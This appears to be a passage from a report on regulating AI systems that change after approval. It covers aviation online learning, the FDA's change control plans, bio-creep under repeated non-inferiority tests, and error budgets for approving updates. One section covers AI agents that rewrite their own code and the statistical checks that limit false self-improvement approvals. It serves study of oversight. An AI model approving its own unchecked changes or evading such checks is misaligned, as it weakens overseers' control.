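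Even locked neural networks are hard to certify, because engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, and they cannot do this with a network's weights. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

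### Whether to exclude online learning

NASA's flights provide good reasons for excluding learning in flight. The first design made the aircraft harder to fly after one kind of failure, even though the engineers had tested it extensively in simulation. Bomben and colleagues also found that it needed a great deal of tuning, which they said contradicted the promise that it could cope with unforeseen damage. The conventional controller was already fairly robust and the pilots adapted too, so the networks could improve control less than the engineers expected. An accident could also set the field back. Burken and colleagues note that research on adaptive control, which began in the 1950s, declined after an X-15 rocket plane crashed.

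The argument for letting controllers learn in flight is that nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. Bosworth cites an aircraft lost in 1984, when its wings changed angle without the matching transfer of fuel and the change in stability was more than its control system could handle. A controller that learned might have kept the aircraft stable, and the canard flights show that learning can restore lost stability. The redesign also shows that engineers can find and fix faults in the learning.

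Excluding online learning from passenger aircraft is the better choice for now, because it would help only in rare emergencies and a fault in the learning could cause an emergency. Excluding it from all aircraft would be a mistake, because engineers need flight experience to find faults like the F-15's. The FAA recommends gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones, where it accepts more risk. A good first candidate would be a controller that starts learning only after damage, has limited authority and resets its weights after landing, so that anything it learned wrongly would not carry over to the next flight.

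### Whether "rank applicants fairly" has a boundary

The provider of the invented shop tool could set a numerical boundary. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. The tool could return to its last approved version whenever the interview rate for women fell below four-fifths of the rate for men.

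The monitor would be far too slow. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a vacancy, and the chain interviews the top ten. If six are men and four are women, the ratio is 0.67, which breaks the rule. But a tool that chose people at random would interview four or fewer women in 36 per cent of such vacancies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between interview rates of 25 and 20 per cent, the chain would need about 1,100 applicants of each sex, or 55 vacancies. By then it would already have turned people away, whereas a drone that reaches its safety margin can still climb back.

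Equal interview rates are also just one definition of fairness. The tool could select the right number of women for interviews and still pick the wrong ones. Another definition requires the tool to be equally accurate for both groups, and the two definitions generally conflict when the groups differ in the share of people who would do well. Someone has to choose between them before a monitor can enforce either. The fallback is also uncertain, because the last approved version may be out of date or unfair in ways the assessor missed.

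Limited authority transfers better to hiring. The provider could keep a locked ranking and let the learning part move each applicant by at most five places, which limits how far each decision can depart from the evaluated version. With ten interviews, the learning could change the outcome only for people whom the locked model ranked between sixth and fifteenth, and at most five people per vacancy could lose an interview because of it. They might still be treated unfairly, but the limit on their number applies from the first vacancy.

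Other parts of the purpose have boundaries that software can check immediately. The tool can refuse to run unless an entry-level shop job is vacant, and it can reject the records of existing employees. These checks would stop the regional manager who wanted to use it to choose whom to dismiss, unless he entered his staff as applicants.

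## The US plan that approves medical device changes in advance

The FAA expects a company to put every new version of a learned system through safety assurance, but the FDA lets medical device makers get updates approved in advance. When a company applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the updates it covers without applying again.

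Such a plan is an exception to the FDA's normal rules. The most common route to the US market is a 510(k) submission, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The company must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), and the company generally has to file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. Smaller changes need only a record in the company's files, but retraining a diagnostic model can easily require a submission, so a company that retrained every quarter could have to file four a year.

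### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a specific legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, require labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and require the company to notify people if the device does not work as the plan intended.

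Section 515C is law, but most of the detail is in FDA guidance, which is not binding and uses "should" to mark a recommendation. The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between the two, the most noticeable being that the title now covered AI in general and not only machine learning. The FDA (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, having removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). The summary in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) shows no change in what the guidance covers.

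The developments in 2026 came from documents other than the guidance. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised a document on how other countries can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The IMDRF (2026) says the plans are useful because software needs frequent updates, and traditional review can delay those that would help patients. The same month, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that asks for views on medical devices that use generative AI but sets no rules. It had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

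### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company intends to make, with the reasons and expected performance for each. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the company can test, so a general promise to improve accuracy would not qualify. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another maker's scanner, and tailoring the device to a subgroup of the approved patients once there are enough data on them.

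The second part, the modification protocol, is usually the most demanding because it sets out how the company will build, test and release each change. The company first explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients the device is for, and how it will replace old data as medical practice changes. It also has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model and say what it will do if it uses the same test data more than once. Every test needs a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. If that evidence is doctors' opinions, the FDA asks how many doctors there will be, what qualifications they will have and how the company will combine their answers.

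The company next describes its retraining methods, stating which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a measured drift or a scheduled date.

In the protocol, the company also sets its performance measurements, statistical tests and pass marks before it has the new version. This gives it written thresholds, though they are its own and not the agreed ones that participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops wanted. The FDA also asks how the company will make sure that a gain on one measure, such as sensitivity (the share of real cases the device catches), does not hide an unacceptable loss on another. The company compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The original serves as a fixed reference, which Microsoft's Foundry lacks because each improvement there becomes the next baseline.

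Finally, the protocol covers how the company will deliver the update to devices, what it will tell users, how it will monitor the results and, where applicable, when it would roll the update back.

If a new version misses its pass mark, the company must record the failure and must not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted data file would be a fair reason. But the company makes this judgement itself, and it has an interest in the outcome.

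The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with them. It compares the device after each single change with the unmodified device. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve made under a plan. The software helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup it assessed. The device is retrained periodically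 and stays locked between updates.

### An intensive care monitor, from authorisation to update

One of the hypothetical devices in the FDA's guidance is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the false alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

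The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If, for example, the original device catches 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points, the manufacturer must show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87 per cent, allowing for chance.

1. The company collects new data as the protocol describes and retrains the model.
2. It tests the new version on 1,000 episodes that it kept out of training. The new version catches 895 of them, or 89.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87.6 to 91.4.
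3. The whole interval is above 87 and false alarms have fallen significantly, so the version passes.
4. The company updates the labelling, tells users, files its records and releases the version. It sends nothing to the FDA for approval.

With only 200 test episodes, the same 89.5 per cent would have failed, because the interval would have reached down to about 85 per cent. A company that wants to use its plan therefore has to collect enough cases. The margin also allows an updated device to be slightly worse on one measure. A version that really caught 88 per cent of episodes could pass with a large enough test, and would miss 20 more in every 1,000 than the original. The FDA can accept that trade in advance if it thinks fewer false alarms are worth it. Because the margin is measured from the original device, the next update cannot drop a further 3 points.

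In the FDA's second scenario, the company retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Neither the sensitivity nor the false alarm rate changes, but the company finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The company needs a new submission because predicting a problem is a different task from detecting one, and the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

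The scenario depends on the company noticing the new ability and wanting to claim it. If the company released the model without a new claim, nurses would still get some alarms earlier and might start to treat them as forecasts. The plan's tests would not reveal this, because they measure only the task in the plan.

Successful alarms could also distort the records used for retraining, as in the invented ward. The FDA's example questions for companies cover bias in new data but not this problem directly. A company should still address it when explaining its reference standard.

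### Which changes stay within the purpose

A plan cannot cover a new intended use, because section 515C requires the device to stay within its existing one. The FDA distinguishes the intended use, which is the device's general purpose, from the indications for use, which name the condition and the patients. It says a plan should generally not change the indications either, because most such changes are hard to judge in advance. The agency may allow a few, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional component. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists "slight adaptations in the intended use" among the acceptable changes, which is looser than the FDA's wording. A company may tailor a device to a subgroup of the approved patients, but it may not add patients from outside that group.

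The FDA's other examples show where it draws the line.

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, with a different reference standard from the plan's |
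| Assistant for ultrasound scans of the shoulder | Finding abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better results in a subgroup of children |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Catching more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs too |
| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Finding lesions faster with no unacceptable loss of accuracy | Using data from patients outside the intended population |

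The skin software would have new users, the X-ray software a new task and the cancer system new patients, so all three would leave their intended purpose. The ultrasound and ventilator changes would stay within theirs, but they still need new submissions. The ultrasound device was already approved for children, but the company had not described the change in advance. The ventilator change was in the plan, but the company did not follow its own method. The FDA therefore requires re-approval for some changes that stay within a device's intended purpose.

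Before releasing a change, a company checks whether the plan describes it and whether the company followed the plan's protocol. If both are true, the company records the change and goes ahead. If the plan does not describe the change, the normal rules on new submissions apply. If the plan describes the change but the company departed from the protocol, it will probably have to file a new submission, because plans contain only changes that would otherwise have needed one. Not making a planned change does not count as a departure. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

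Section 515C also limits how far a plan can shift the standard for other products. If a new device's predicate has a plan, the new device must be compared with the version of the predicate that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears a later submission for the changed device, the changed version can become a predicate, so small losses can also add up this way. The FDA says it does not intend to review the earlier changes again as part of that submission, though the company must summarise them.

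The plan does not govern how a hospital uses an unchanged device. If a hospital moves the intensive care monitor to an ordinary ward, the plan does not apply, even though the setting and the patients are new, because the company has not modified the device.

### Automatic changes and changes at one site

The guidance covers both manual changes, in which a person reviews or decides something before the update takes effect, and automatic ones, which software makes by itself. The FDA calls the automatic kind "continuous learning". It says it will consider plans for automatic changes, but that they are more complex, and it suggests setting limits on them. It gives no standard limits, and advises companies to discuss their proposals with its reviewers before applying. The FDA is more open to online learning than the aviation regulators, although it has not said what an acceptable case would look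 like.

A company must also say whether a change will be the same everywhere or will differ between hospitals or patients. For local changes, the plan has to describe the local conditions that justify them. In the FDA's ventilator example, the company retrains its model for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies.

Local changes can make a model fit a hospital's patients better, but they are harder to test. A hospital that sees 20 episodes of instability a month would need more than four years to collect the 1,000 used in the monitor's test. A company could pool cases from many hospitals, but the result would be less informative about any one of them. Automatic local updates are harder still to test, because the software would have to run a convincing test on few cases with nobody checking it. For a rare outcome, a monthly automatic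 update at one hospital could not meet a margin as tight as the monitor's.

### What users are told

The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. Users should know that they may have to install updates, which may change the device's performance, its inputs or how they use it. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the device now performs, which data the company used and how it informs users of changes, for instance through a version history. If hospitals have different versions, each should get information about the version it has.

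The labelling should not describe planned changes that are not yet in the device, because a doctor might rely on an ability the device does not have. The FDA recommends instead that the public summary accompanying an authorisation include the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but companies may leave out trade secrets.

The guidance presents some of the most useful protections only as questions for the company to consider. These include whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, whether they can refuse the update, and whether the company will run old patient data through the new model and report any result that meaningfully changes. That last step would matter to a patient whom the previous version had wrongly cleared. Most of the advice concerns users, who are usually clinicians, and the guidance does not recommend telling every patient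 that a device has changed.

### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. These figures cover only 2024. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in all by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Many of these devices predate section 515C.

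The count does not show how many companies have used their plans, or how many of the 28 involve retraining, new inputs or new subgroups. Fibresolve's update was a retraining, and the FDA says that most of the plans it has reviewed are for devices that use machine learning.

There is no well-documented case of an authorised device that learns continuously. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms, and that as of April the FDA had authorised none that use generative AI. An exception may exist, but the plan's record so far consists of periodic retraining and provides little evidence about whether the same approach could control online learning.

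### Public detail, later evidence and cost

A hospital that buys a device with a plan needs to know how far the device might change and on whom the company will test it. Public summaries often lack even basic facts about the original version. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the summaries for the 168 devices from 2024, 46 per cent gave some information about sex, race or ethnicity, and 15.5 per cent gave race or ethnicity. In the FDA's defence, its reviewers see the full plan, and it finalised its advice on summaries only in December 2024, after it had authorised most of those devices. But that advice is only a recommendation. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold a pass mark, because the mark reveals very little about how a model works.

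A more serious weakness is that companies test their own updates after authorisation and keep the results, which the FDA does not normally see before release. Section 515C lets the FDA require companies to notify it when a device does not work as planned, and companies must keep records that inspectors can examine. The FDA also issued draft guidance in 2025 that discusses monitoring devices for data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But a 2025 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, cited by the FDA Group, found that the FDA had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections and that its device centre had shrunk by more than a fifth. These losses matter because the system relies on checks after each update instead of review before it.

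The tests may also become less independent. Some developers use a language model as a judge to grade a medical AI system's answers, then use the grades to train the system or choose between versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA asks for justified reference standards and protected test data but sets no standard for validating such a judge. If the judge that selected an update also tests it, the test can share the update's faults, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA extends its expectation of independence to AI judges but does not say what evidence should support a change selected by one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes a separate clinical evaluation of the change under the plan's protocol, though the feasibility and benefits of this still need testing.

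Companies have the opposite complaint, that plans take too much work. A company has to design and justify tests for changes it may never make, and may have to file again if its methods improve. An analysis on JD Supra of the FDA's 2024 draft guidance on plans for all devices, not just those with AI, advises companies to weigh a plan against launching without one and filing for changes later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues more broadly that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful devices and discourage investment.

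The FDA's main reply is that plans are optional. Kathryn Drzewiecki, who leads its digital health policy team for devices, said that plans can reduce the number of supplemental applications, according to RAPS's *Experts*. If a plan runs into trouble during review, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. For a company that updates its model once every few years, filing an application for each update may well be cheaper. The FDA could make plans more attractive by accepting broader ones, but its reviewers would then approve changes that nobody had described well enough to test.

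## How a series of approved updates can make a system worse

Under the plan for the intensive care monitor, an update could pass even if it caught slightly fewer episodes than the original device. A company that updates its software every month needs a way to stop these losses from adding up, but the FDA's 2019 discussion paper gave no rule for deciding which updates to accept. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tried to supply such a rule in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They treat approval as a long series of statistical tests with no reviewer, and simulate how a device's accuracy changes over the series.

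### Small losses that each pass the test

One of their examples is ContaCT, software that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist if it finds one. In the manufacturer's evaluation, it flagged 87 per cent of patients with a blockage (its sensitivity) and left 89 per cent of those without one unflagged (its specificity).

Retraining often improves one of these figures at the expense of the other, so a rule that allowed no loss at all would block many useful updates. The researchers' rule therefore includes a non-inferiority margin, ε, which is the largest loss that still counts as "no worse". If m_k(f) is the score of version f on measure k, replacing f with f′ is acceptable when

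m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every measure, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one

With ε at 0.05, an update that cut ContaCT's sensitivity to 83 per cent would be acceptable if it raised specificity to 90.

Nobody knows a version's true scores, so the company has to estimate them from new patients' data. It then uses a statistical test, which approves the update only if the results would be very unlikely if the update were unacceptable. The test's level, commonly 0.05, is the highest chance it allows of approving an unacceptable update.

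In one of the study's simulations, each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next. The table applies this pattern to ContaCT's figures as a hypothetical example.

| Version | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Compared with the version before | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 89.0 | | |
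| Update 1 | 84.5 | 90.25 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Update 2 | 85.75 | 87.75 | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| Update 20 | 74.5 | 76.5 | Acceptable | Worse on both |

After 20 updates, both measures are down by 0.125, and the software misses about 25 of every 100 blockages instead of 13. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug can win approval if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, the drugs can get steadily worse even if every trial succeeds.

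Every test in this example gives the correct result, because each update is acceptable compared with the one before it. Testing on more patients would not help, and could speed up the decline by making the small gains easier to prove.

A company could make its system worse through approved updates without meaning to. It might simplify its model, drop an input that is expensive to collect, or repeatedly overfit the model to its training data, meaning the model learns quirks that do not hold for new patients. Feng and colleagues also describe less innocent motives from the history of drugs and devices, such as wanting to make it harder for competitors to compare their products with the company's.

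### Choosing the version to compare with

Comparing every update with the original would stop the decline in the table at the second update. This check works less well once the product has improved. Suppose a device starts at 80 per cent on both measures and a good update raises both to 90. The company then makes 15 updates in the same alternating pattern. Sensitivity ends at 78.75 per cent and specificity at 82.5, so most of the improvement is lost, even though each update was acceptable when compared with both its predecessor and the original. Companies with an FDA plan make the same two comparisons, which would not be enough to protect the gain under this acceptance rule.

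Feng and colleagues' stricter policies require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. If the test results are correct, no measure can fall more than ε below the best level any approved version has reached, however many updates follow. ContaCT's sensitivity could still fall from 87 to 82 per cent, but no further. At 82 per cent, it would miss five more of every 100 blockages than before. Bank regulators address a similar problem by forbidding banks to split one large model change into several small ones.

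These extra comparisons do not raise the chance of a wrong approval, because the test makes them in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. Suppose a new version is acceptable compared with the first two approved versions but not the third. It can be approved only if it wrongly passes the third comparison, and the chance of that is no higher than the test's significance level. The extra comparisons do make it harder for a good update to pass.

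### A budget for mistakes

Testing errors also add up. If a company submits 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the results are independent.

One of the study's policies, called BAC for "bad approval count", limits this with an error budget. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The significance levels of all the tests in a moving window of time must total no more than 0.2. If the window contains 16 tests, an even split gives each a level of 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05. When a test leaves the window, its share returns to the budget. The 0.2 limit keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window to at most 0.2, so the chance of one or more is at most 20 per cent.

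A single budget for the device's whole life would give a stronger guarantee than a window does. But as the company used it up, later tests would have such low significance levels that hardly any update could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. A window lets the company keep updating, but over ten successive windows the policy tolerates up to two bad approvals on average.

The other policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), lets a company earn more budget by proving that its device has improved. A benchmark is an approved version that has passed an extra test against the previous benchmark, this time with no margin. It must be no worse on any measure and better on at least one. The policy then requires

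(sum of test levels in the window) / (1 + new benchmarks in the window) ≤ 0.2

One new benchmark raises the permitted sum from 0.2 to 0.4, and two raise it to 0.6. The extra tests for benchmarks have a separate, similar budget. Feng and colleagues deliberately do not reward ordinary approvals, because a company could accumulate approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

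### Six policies compared

The study simulated six policies for a device with two measures, sensitivity and specificity, and a margin of 0.05:

- Blind approves every update.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version, at a level of 0.05.
- Baseline tests each update against the original, also at 0.05.
- BAC tests each update against every approved version, within the budget of 0.2.
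- BABR does the same but can earn more budget.
- Fixed never approves an update.

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. In "steady decline", the developer proposes updates like those in the ContaCT table for 200 time points. In "rise and fall", which lasts 100 time points, the proposals improve for the first 15, then switch between getting worse and getting better every 10 time points. In "growing data", the developer retrains the same kind of model on more and more patients over 40 time points. In "large gains", which lasts 20 time points, each proposal is 4 percentage points better than the current version on both measures.

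Each cell gives the average number of bad approvals in the worst window, followed by the device's average sensitivity over the whole run.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Growing data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 15.00; 76.2% | 3.84; 92.2% | 0; 79.0% |
| Reset | 1.18; 76.1% | 0.02; 79.1% | 0.08; 84.0% | 0; 77.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06; 78.1% | 6.30; 76.6% | 0.10; 84.5% | 0; 77.9% |
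| BAC | 0; 78.4% | 0; 78.7% | 0.02; 82.5% | 0; 75.3% |
| BABR | 0; 78.4% | 0; 78.7% | 0.04; 82.5% | 0; 75.7% |
| Fixed | 0; 78.8% | 0; 69.7% | 0; 57.4% | 0; 68.2% |

Reset failed in the simulation of steady decline. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity ended at 71.5 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for a device that never changed. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and then stopped. Baseline worked in the steady decline but failed when quality rose and fell, because almost any update looked acceptable compared with a weak original. It approved about 42 updates in that simulation, and sensitivity ended at 74.9 per cent, five points below Reset's result.

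The results for growing data show a drawback of strict control. Blind made by far the most bad approvals, yet its average sensitivity was almost ten points higher than BAC's. The developer's proposals were getting better overall, so a slightly worse version did little damage before a better one replaced it, while the cautious policies kept an old model in use for longer. BAC and BABR had nearly caught up by the end of the run, but until then patients would have had the weaker device.

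A regulator who writes the rule in advance doesn't know which kind of developer it will face. BAC and BABR are the safer choice because they did reasonably well in all four simulations, whereas each of the simpler policies did badly in at least one simulation for which the researchers reported its results. BABR's extra budget made almost no difference, raising average sensitivity by only 0.4 percentage points over BAC even with large gains.

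Feng and colleagues concede that neither policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. Re-approval would then happen on a schedule, whether or not a test had detected a problem.

### When the patients change

BAC's guarantee assumes that the patients and their data stay much the same, so that a version that is better today will still be better next month. The researchers tested this by making accuracy rise and fall in waves. When the accuracy of all the versions rose and fell together, BAC still made very few mistakes. When a worse version sometimes looked better for a while, BAC approved some of these versions. Average sensitivity was then 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for a device that was never updated.

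Changing data also make test results harder to interpret. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by FDA researchers, separate change in the model from change in the test data by running the old version on both the old and the new test sets:

learning = new version on new data − old version on new data

potential = old version on old data − old version on new data

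The change in the reported score is learning minus potential. Suppose the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the old version also scores 0.8 on the new test data, learning is zero and potential is −0.2, so the whole rise comes from easier test data.

The paper's third measure, retention, is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting more. With the paper's settings, a set five updates older than the most recent earlier set counts only 8 per cent as much. A slow loss of accuracy on the kind of patients covered by the original approval could therefore have little effect on the average, so a company would do well to report the score on the original test set separately.

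Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, takes on the problem of changing data directly. Instead of choosing one approval policy in advance, the method runs several at once, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have done well. After each period it updates the weights by

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

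Here loss measures how bad the predictions were, and λ sets how quickly the weights respond. In the paper's simulations λ averaged 1.6. At that value, if two policies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period, the worse one has 4 per cent of the better one's weight after ten periods.

The system can also abstain and, for example, refer the patient to a doctor. Abstaining has a fixed loss, δ, however much the patients change, so the method can try risky policies and abstain when they fail. If the data do not shift too far from one period to the next, the average loss stays below δ + ε.

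That guarantee is fairly loose. In the simulations, Feng set δ to the original model's loss and ε to 60 per cent of δ, so the average loss could reach 1.6 times the original's without violating the guarantee. The method did much better than this, and matched or beat the best single policy in all four simulations.

Feng also tested the new method on a decade of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, using a model that predicted deaths and was retrained every quarter. The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the ten years. Average loss was 0.075 with blind approval and about 0.08 with the new method, which gradually shifted towards blind approval. The drift in these records was mild, partly because the dates had been randomly shifted to protect patients' privacy. On Yelp reviews, where the dates were exact and the drift was clearer, repeated testing did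 best and the new method came close.

Feng's method needs someone to take over when the system abstains, and a correctly recorded outcome for every patient it learns from. Successful alerts can make the recorded outcomes misleading, as in the invented ward, and no approval policy that relies on those records will detect the problem. The method also tracks a single measure of loss, so it could miss a fall in sensitivity that is offset by a rise in specificity.

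### Testing many updates on the same data

BAC tests each update on patients who arrive after the company has proposed it. Many companies cannot collect enough new cases for every update and would prefer to reuse one test set, but they may then gradually fit the product to that set.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit how much reused test data can influence later updates. They tell the developer only whether each update passed, so the next proposal can depend on the data only through past passes and failures. Each sequence of results can lead to a different next update, so ten rounds of updates give 1,023 possible tests. Dividing a 5 per cent allowance for false approvals equally among them would leave each test with a significance level of about 0.00005, which few real improvements could meet.

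The paper's alternative is to recycle the budget, so that when an update passes, its share goes to the tests that follow. A company that is confident in its updates can put the whole 5 per cent on the first test and pass it along after each success, so that every test has the full 5 per cent until one fails. The methods also save budget by taking into account that successive versions of a model tend to be very similar.

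This problem has become more pressing with AI agents that rewrite their own instructions or code, because they can propose hundreds of versions in one run. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and tested them on the same 2,000 examples every round. They repeated the experiment 30 times. Keeping whichever change scored highest led to about 390 approvals, of which 75 brought no real improvement. Their method, which divides one error budget among all possible histories of approvals, approved about 96 changes, none of them falsely.

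Each candidate's share of the budget shrinks quickly. With a total of 5 per cent, eight candidates per round and two approvals so far, each candidate in the tenth round gets about two in a billion. The method still worked because the test set was large and some of the improvements were big. But the careless rule ended with almost the same accuracy, a gain of 7.04 percentage points against 7.02, so the false approvals did little lasting harm in this experiment.

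### Whether a budget across updates is worth its cost

ZayxShawn (2026) argues in *PACE* that testing each update properly is enough and that a correction across rounds is too cautious. In the paper's experiments, one such correction sometimes missed the only real improvement available. Keeping every change that raised the score produced 30 to 42 per cent false approvals, while testing each change separately produced none. The experiments were small, with five runs per setting and 40 test problems. The test's guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so an agent that tested 200 useless changes at a 5 per cent significance level could still approve ten of them on average.

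Some evidence for this view comes from researchers who favour a total budget. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds on Feng, Emerson and Simon's study. It gives the kth test a level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], so the levels add up to no more than 0.05 over any number of tests. In four sets of simulations, at most 0.2 per cent of runs with this budget contained a false approval, compared with 3 to 4 per cent when every test had a level of 0.05. Almost all of the difference came from updates that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. The budget also lowered final performance and increased the amount of testing in all four sets. In a related calculation, the chance of detecting a modest improvement fell from 29 per cent at a level of 0.05 to under 5 per cent at the level of the tenth test.

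ZayxShawn's position therefore looks reasonable for updates that must beat the previous version on a single score, provided that a false approval does little harm. With a medical device, however, a bad version can hurt patients while it is in use, and a rule that weighs several measures usually needs a margin of permitted loss. An error budget cannot prevent losses within that margin. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires a gain on target tasks and no more than a set loss on control tasks, with one error budget for all rounds. But it compares each program only with its immediate parent, so whenever the permitted loss is above zero, performance on the control tasks can decline gradually, as it did under Reset.

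Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prevent a series of updates from making a system worse by holding every version to the same fixed limit. They studied AI agents that analyse experiments, including one that decides whether a new feature in a shopping app has increased sales enough to launch. The limit was a 5 per cent rate of false launches (launches of features that don't help). Before each update, the researchers simulated new experiments in which the feature had no benefit and counted how often the agent launched it anyway. Without any check, the rate reached 18.3 per cent. With the check, it never exceeded 4.4 per cent, and the agent still gained 96 per cent of the extra ability to detect useful features that valid updates could have given it.

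A third rule approved any version that was better than the previous one at detecting useful features. In its worst run the false launch rate reached 81.7 per cent, because an agent that launches nearly everything will launch nearly every useful feature. Sun, Zeng and Wang suggest that their approach could support the FDA's change plans. But the approach depends on simulating realistic cases with known answers, which is much easier for a sales experiment than for a brain scan.

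### Why a change of purpose can pass every test

Feng, Emerson and Simon assume that the device's intended use stays the same, and their policies use only accuracy to decide whether to approve an update. The policies can include measures for particular groups of patients, which would reveal an update that harmed one of those groups. But no policy of this kind can detect that people have started using the device for something else.

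If a hospital began sending patients home whenever ContaCT did not flag their scans, 13 of every 100 patients with a blockage would go home untreated, even though the software and its 87 per cent sensitivity had not changed. Testing proposed updates would not catch this, because nobody would have proposed one.

A policy can even reward scope drift if it uses the wrong measure of quality. If the provider of the shop tool used BABR with the keep rate as that measure, a proven rise in the rate would count as a new benchmark and earn the provider a larger budget for further updates in the same direction.

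## The EU AI Act's test for when a changed system needs a new assessment

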